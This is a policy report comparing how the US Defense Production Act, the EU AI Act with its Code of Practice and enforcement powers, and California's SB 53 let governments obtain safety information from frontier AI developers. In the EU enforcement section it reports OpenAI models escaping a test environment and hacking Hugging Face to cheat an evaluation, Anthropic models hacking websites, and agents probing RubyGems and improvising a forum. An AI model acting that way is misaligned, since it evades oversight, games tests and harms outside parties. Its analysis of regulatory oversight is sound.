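The Act returned to the AI debate in February 2026, over a power other than required reporting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on February 26, Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove these safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the next day, so the theory that the Act could compel the company to remove the safeguards went untested.

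That theory rested on Title I, the power to compel supply. The government places a "rated" order, which the company must accept and fill before its other work. This works well for steel or ammunition, where the company already sells the product and the only question is who gets it first. Anthropic did not offer anyone a version of Claude without its restrictions. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were terms of sale, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. A court might have ruled either way.

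A demand for information avoids this dispute. The company hands over facts it already has, without changing its product or giving up its choice of customers. It therefore has much less to object to, and a president has a much stronger legal position.

But the two powers belong to the same Act, and officials could use one to prepare for the other. A company that reports candidly how good its model is at finding software flaws helps the government judge whether the model is worth commandeering. That is another reason for the kind of limit on use that OpenAI had requested. After the Pentagon's threat to use the Act to get a frontier model on its own terms, it would also be hard to object to the survey on the ground that such models have nothing to do with national defense.

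### What a president could order today

While the Act remains in force, the president could have the Commerce Department send every frontier developer a mandatory survey. The survey could cover training compute, planned training runs, security, test results and the use of models inside the company. Section 705 applies whether or not a product has reached the market, so a developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would also have to answer. Officials could also inspect records or take sworn testimony.

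A permanent reporting rule would take only slightly longer. The Act exempts regulations issued under it from the usual rulemaking procedure and normally requires only 30 days for public comment. Agencies sometimes don't wait that long. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a set of procedures for rated orders in the energy sector, was due to take effect on publication in early December, before the public had commented.

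The president could not use section 705 to stop a training run or block a release. The section also probably could not make a company run a test it had chosen not to run, because the power to "obtain" information and require reports and records fits existing results much better than tests that have not been run. Biden's order did not try to compel such tests.

A new administration could easily undo any of these measures. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and repealing it took one signature. A new administration can end a survey by not sending the next one. An agency has to issue another rule to remove a final rule, but under the 2024 proposal developers would have given detailed answers only when the bureau asked for them. An administration could therefore have left the rule in place and stopped sending questions. Congress could prevent that by requiring the reports in a statute,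 as several pending bills would.

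## Duties that come with the European market: what the EU AI Act makes developers file

The European Union's reporting duties are set by legislation, so a new administration cannot cancel them by signing an order, as Trump did with Biden's order. The duties for makers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026, and developers deal mainly with its AI Office.

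### Whom the Act binds

The Act binds "providers", which develop a general-purpose AI model, or have one developed for them, and place it on the EU market under their own name. It applies wherever the provider is based. OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral AI in Paris, except that a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is uncertain how far the duties cover a model still in testing.

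The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is vague, because it depends on whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

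A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally doesn't become a provider. The Commission treats it as one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then the company has to document only its own changes.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

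The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second reaches it in about 28 hours. Frontier training runs have grown a great deal since the EU chose the figure, so it now covers models well behind the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the official text of late July 2026 still had the original number.

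A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification to the Commission, that its model is large but not especially capable. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing does not postpone them. The burden of proof is on the provider, so a company claiming its model is not especially capable has to give the Commission evidence of what the model can do.

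The Commission can also designate a model that is under the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. Designation lets the Commission cover strong models trained with little compute, but officials have to notice a model first, which is far easier once customers are using it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new reasons.

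### Two weeks to notify

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters most because large training runs take months of planning and a reserved share of the company's chips. Providers are therefore able to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, according to recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

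The developer has to show in the notice that the model meets the condition, so it gives the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Commission therefore learns early that a large model is coming, but little about what the model will be able to do. The EU has no equivalent of the questions that would have followed each notice under the American rule proposed in 2024.

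The public doesn't see the notification. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, but Article 52 lets it protect trade secrets when it does.

### Documents that wait for a request

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider has to hand it over only when the AI Office asks, and national authorities normally ask through the AI Office.

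Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum that providers must document. All providers must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute, energy use and intended tasks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the results and criteria, and describe any adversarial testing they carried out, such as red-teaming.

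Companies that build products on a model automatically receive a separate set of documents to help them understand its abilities and limits. The public receives only a summary of the training content, which is mainly useful to copyright holders and does not cover capabilities. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents, unless the model carries systemic risk.

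### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
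- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

The first duty closes the largest gap in Biden's order. In the EU, a provider that runs no tests breaks the law.

Only the incident duty obliges a company to send anything without being asked. The company records its evaluation results in the technical documentation and provides them only if the AI Office requests them. Article 55 names no document that the company must file on risk mitigation or security. Routine filing comes from a voluntary code.

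### The Code of Practice and the safety framework

Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to show that they comply until the EU has a formal technical standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate for this purpose.

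Under the chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company first adopts a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the framework has to define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the company's model has not reached. It also has to include an estimate of when the company will have a model that goes past the highest level reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to justify it.

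These forecasts are probably the most useful early warning in the European system because they describe what a company thinks its models will soon be able to do, whereas a compute notification shows only that a big model is on the way.

The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval. The company must reassess the framework at least once a year, including any occasions when it failed to follow its own rules.

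### The Model Report

The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers a particular model. The company must get it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Customers could then be using a model for three weeks before officials saw its test results.

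The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, under criteria it wrote, and the AI Office does not approve the report before release. The Code is therefore a disclosure regime rather than a licensing one, although the Commission now has other powers it can use if it disagrees with the company.

Companies have to update the report when something undermines its reasoning. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless a model hasn't changed, is no more dangerous than an earlier one the company has already shown to be acceptable, or is about to be replaced by a stronger one.

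The Code names four risks that every report must cover:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could help someone cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

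Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The acceleration of AI research is not one of the four, but the Code covers it indirectly. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of risk, and its description of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models. In the Model Report, the company must describe how it has used the model to develop and oversee other models, and outline the techniques, including the use of other AI, that it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. The Code doesn't require any of the figures that Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as the share of computing power that goes to internal models, so a company could describe its internal use truthfully and still leave officials with little idea of how much faster its research was going.

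### What a report must say about one capability

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Cyber offence is one of the four named risks, so the company can't leave it out. It might consider a scenario in which criminals with modest skills use the model to shut down a hospital. Its safety framework might set one danger level for a model that can take over a small company's network without human help, and a higher one for a model that can do the same to a well-defended network.

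The company tests the model 20 times on a simulated small network. With the safeguards removed, the model succeeds 12 times. With the safeguards on, it succeeds once. The report would then have to cover the following:

- both results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and how the model compared with human experts, if it has such a comparison;
- what the company did to bring out the model's full ability, because a lazy test makes any model look safe;
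- at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced in the test;
- an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and a comparison of the risk with the safeguards in place and with the model at full strength;
- how the safeguards work, their limitations, and why the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error;
- what would overturn that conclusion, such as the discovery of a reliable way around the safeguards.

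The requirement to include sample transcripts is useful because they let a reader see how close the model came to succeeding on the tasks it failed, which a score of 12 out of 20 doesn't show. The AI Office can also ask for more transcripts.

The Code requires a Model Report to include the evidence behind a risk rating, so that officials can disagree with the rating. A rating alone, such as the "low" that Anthropic gave its misalignment risk, would not be enough.

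The company would also need independent outside evaluators to test the model, and would have to attach any available reports from them. It can skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other things, that means scoring no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. Any model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to think it too dangerous. This second exemption is sensible for small, weak models, and few frontier releases should qualify for it by late 2026.

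All of this is still the company's own account, apart from what the outside evaluators write. A dishonest company could choose flattering samples and call them random, but it would have to falsify a detailed record, which is harder and riskier than writing a vague summary.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no specific deadline. The Code sets specific deadlines, which depend on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

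| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims and the chain of events. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

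The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that discovers an incident late can still report it on time. If the website hacks that Anthropic found only when it reviewed old test runs counted as serious breaches, the five days would have started with that discovery. Under the Code, companies should look for incidents, but the suggested methods, such as user feedback, bug bounties and reading police and media reports, are mostly suited to finding harm done by released models and would probably not have uncovered these hacks sooner.

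A failed safeguard that causes no known harm is not a serious incident, so Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats would probably not have triggered any of the deadlines in the table. But if such a failure materially undermined a company's case that the risk was acceptable, the company would have to update its Model Report and send the update to the AI Office. The Model Report may therefore be more useful than the incident rules for learning about such failures.

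### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold innovation back and calling Europe's approach to AI "the wrong path", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Act itself still binds Meta, as it does any Chinese company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

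A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that has not signed has to show the Commission some other means of compliance, and the Commission judges whether it is adequate. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

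A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore sends the AI Office less automatically. It still has to notify the Commission of its large models, keep its technical documentation ready and report serious incidents. But it has not promised to send a safety framework or a Model Report, and the Code's deadlines in days don't apply to it. The AI Office can ask for much the same material, but it has to write the requests itself. That may be manageable while Meta is the only large Western holdout. It would be a serious burden if several big developers left the Code, because the most informative parts of the European system are in the Code, which is voluntary.

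### What the public sees

The public gets much less than the AI Office. The Act guarantees the public the summary of training content and the list of models with systemic risk. Signatories of the Code also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The company makes the first judgment about whether a summary is necessary and what to leave out.

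Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and information bearing on national security. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, so they could still alert people to a dangerous model.

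*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes an arrangement in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Articles 53 and 55 both list trade secrets among the information that Article 78 protects, so the Act expects providers to hand them over. Companies may still resist, and the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade secrecy claims would make the Act harder to enforce.

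The Code lets a company redact information from a Model Report only if national security laws require the company to withhold it. An American company that uses classified material to test a model's weapons capabilities could use this exception, so the AI Office may learn less about some of the most dangerous capabilities than about others.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, the amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. These requirements now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

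The rules for general-purpose models are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not delay them. A company that releases a frontier model in Europe today has to comply with Articles 51 to 55 immediately.

The original Act included a separate grace period for older models. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance. This exempts few of today's important models, because developers have replaced most of their 2025 models with stronger ones.

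The AI Office began talking to developers before it had enforcement powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that it has received information from providers since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce risk. It intends to keep trying these talks first, and to use formal requests, model access and fines if the talks fail.

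## Demanding documents and access: the European Commission's powers and their first use

Much of the documentation the AI Act requires stays in developers' own files until officials ask for it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand those files, test models itself, order changes and fine companies that refuse. It sent its first formal demands 22 days later.

### Requests for information

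The mildest power is the information request. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets officials request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" needed to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Officials can therefore ask for material that companies have no standing duty to prepare, such as the logs of a particular test run.

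The Commission's power is narrower than section 705 of the Defense Production Act in one respect. The US Commerce Department can use section 705 to survey an industry's ability to support national defense, but the Commission has to connect its questions to the provider's compliance. This connection is easy to make for dangerous capabilities, which Article 55 covers. It is harder to make for a question about how much AI speeds up a company's own research, although the Code of Practice touches on that subject too.

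A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act leaves the length of the deadline to the Commission. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request.

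### Access to the model

The AI Office must meet more conditions to evaluate a model itself than to request documents. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board and have one of two grounds. The first is to check compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk at the EU level, typically after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk but requires no earlier request for information, so a company with a frontier model can't delay an evaluation just by answering questions slowly.

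A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. Under Article 92, access can include source code, but source code reveals little about what a model can do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, is more useful because it lets officials ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and more. That could include "helpful-only" versions, which reveal a model's capabilities much better than the version customers get.

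The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. This is sensible, because a company that could watch the tests would learn what officials look for and could prepare its next model accordingly. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the developers, so applying the independence requirement strictly would leave few candidates. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision.

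Before August, the Commission could get access to models only if developers agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI's offer, made while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said then that the Commission would use its new powers to gain access to Mythos "if needed".

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

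The strongest power, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, has three parts. The Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Under the second part, officials who believe a company's safeguards are weak have to evaluate the model before they can order better ones. They can avoid this if the company offers its own remedies in a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make those remedies binding.

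The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures, so a company whose launch was blocked this way could argue that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the Act did not.

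### The ceiling on fines

Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring an information request. Christoph gives it as 1% of annual worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, against 3% or €15 million for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. The law itself has only one ceiling. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reflects the Act as amended in July 2026, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It lists four kinds of conduct, and all four fall under that ceiling:

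1. breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
2. failing to comply with an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failing to carry out measures requested under Article 93;
4. refusing access for an evaluation.

The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, which sets that limit for misleading answers to national authorities.

Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. At 1%, the maximum fine for ignoring the Commission would have been about €3 billion, and a company with a serious violation to hide might have paid less by staying silent than by answering honestly. The single ceiling removes that incentive. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum is $150 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

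Fines may be far lower. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the Code of Practice. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes, including an information request, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

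Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. But the paragraph that grants the Commission its power mentions only fines, so it is doubtful that the Commission could impose periodic payments.

### The requests of August 24

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

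Most of the companies that the Commission questioned probably had to answer only about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reported that the Commission had put copyright questions to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others.

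In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

None of these questions is directly about what a model can do. Companies that signed the Code already send their test results in Model Reports, and the questions about outside evaluators help officials decide how much to trust those results. A company that gives evaluators a few days with a restricted version has weaker evidence than one that gives them weeks with the safeguards off.

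Under EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request for information unanswered but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The AI Act makes no exception for unanswered requests. Article 91 says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for any failure to comply. In practice the Commission appears to be more patient. Euractiv reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company risks a fine if it does not answer the second.

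The Commission did not initially name the companies. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received demands, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The power matters especially for the Chinese firms, because the large Chinese developers have not signed the Code.

### Models that broke out of their tests

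The Commission's most detailed questions concern two sets of incidents that became public in July. In the first, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. The second set is the three hacks by Anthropic's models.

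Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Virkkunen also told the scientific panel in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

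The Commission has stronger powers over these companies than any other regulator, but when it questioned both of them again in November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it was still asking how many incidents there had been. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked where the incidents had affected the EU, how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

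Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies for records on safety incidents in October. Unlike Representative Casar's letters, a subpoena is compulsory.

### The incident OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but not an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

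A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported the incident as EU rules require, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but doesn't clearly say how serious they have to be. The Code sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attempt to exploit a flaw may not count as one. OpenAI also didn't report an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company interprets the duty as covering only its worst incidents.

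OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior, according to PYMNTS. That is a fair complaint about odd cases like the German website, but a weaker excuse for not reporting a possible attack on a software registry, because a company in doubt can report the incident and explain its doubts. Information requests can partly make up for narrow reporting, since officials can ask about every incident, not only the serious ones. But officials usually have to suspect an incident before they ask about it, and in the RubyGems case outsiders revealed the details.

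The incident happened in May, when the duty to report already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission may therefore find it easier to punish OpenAI for an incomplete answer to a request sent since August than for the missing report.

### Toward formal proceedings

Both companies have answered the requests. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or in January.

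Opening proceedings is the step toward a fine, but the Commission can use its other powers without opening them, and it could still test the models or ask for changes first. The companies have a strong counterargument, since the Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers models still in testing.

### A small staff and borrowed evidence

Stan reported that, days before the AI Office's powers began, the unit that would use them had 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for those working on AI safety. That is roughly one official for each of the more than 30 companies to question, though colleagues elsewhere in the office presumably handle copyright. Christoph cites a recent report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

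The shortage matters most for evaluations. A request takes the Commission little effort because the company does most of the work. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work, and the Commission can't use Article 93 to order a company to reduce a systemic risk until it has tested the model.

The office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *AI scientific panel* reports that the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable form of help, because an employee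 can tell officials which question to ask.

Even so, officials mostly have to rely on what companies give them. In November several civil society groups, including Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell in sending EU leaders an open letter. The letter, which Uuk summarizes, points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results, and to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The law already allows most of this, so the groups are in effect asking for money and political support. Article 92 lets officials run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account of its model, and its preconditions are not hard to meet if companies' replies to the information requests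 are inadequate.

### Learning from the Digital Services Act

Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act's rules for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, then TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission act.

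If the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open on the schedule Bloomberg reported, the AI Office will have moved about as fast with far fewer people. Its job is also harder, because the evidence about an AI model in testing is inside the company, whereas anyone with an account can see much of what goes wrong on a social network.

The comparison is less encouraging on speed. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case. At that pace, a fine over the 2026 hacks would come around the end of 2028, when the companies will probably have retired the models involved. Binding commitments and interim measures are likely to be more useful than fines against a current danger, because the Commission can use them while the model is still running.

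## Duties to publish and to report: California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and to tell the state about a short list of serious events. It does not let state officials demand a company's files or run their own tests on a model, as the European Commission can. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later.

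### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was the second attempt at such a law by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, July 2025 hearing analysis). Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

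Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they delivered the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state should let companies design their own safety practices, because they know their models best, but make them disclose enough for others to check. As a cautionary example, it cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

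Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, which had until then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new version as applying the report's approach.

### Who has to comply

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The federal rule proposed in 2024 was unclear on this point.

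A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much compute to do so. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore probably doesn't become one. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little would be exempt from most of them, however powerful its models were.

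No company has to tell the state that it has started a training run or crossed the threshold. California has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice, so officials have to work out from public information which companies the law covers.

### Catastrophic risk

The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. Lost share value doesn't count as damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

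- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

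The second item on the list applies only when there is "no meaningful human oversight", so it would not cover an attack in which criminals used a model to shut down a hospital and directed it throughout. The EU's Code of Practice would require a company to consider such an attack. The July 2025 version of the bill covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The law also has no category for models that speed up AI research, so a company has to consider that effect only if it could foreseeably lead to one of the listed harms.

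### Critical safety incidents

A critical safety incident, the kind a developer must report, is any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

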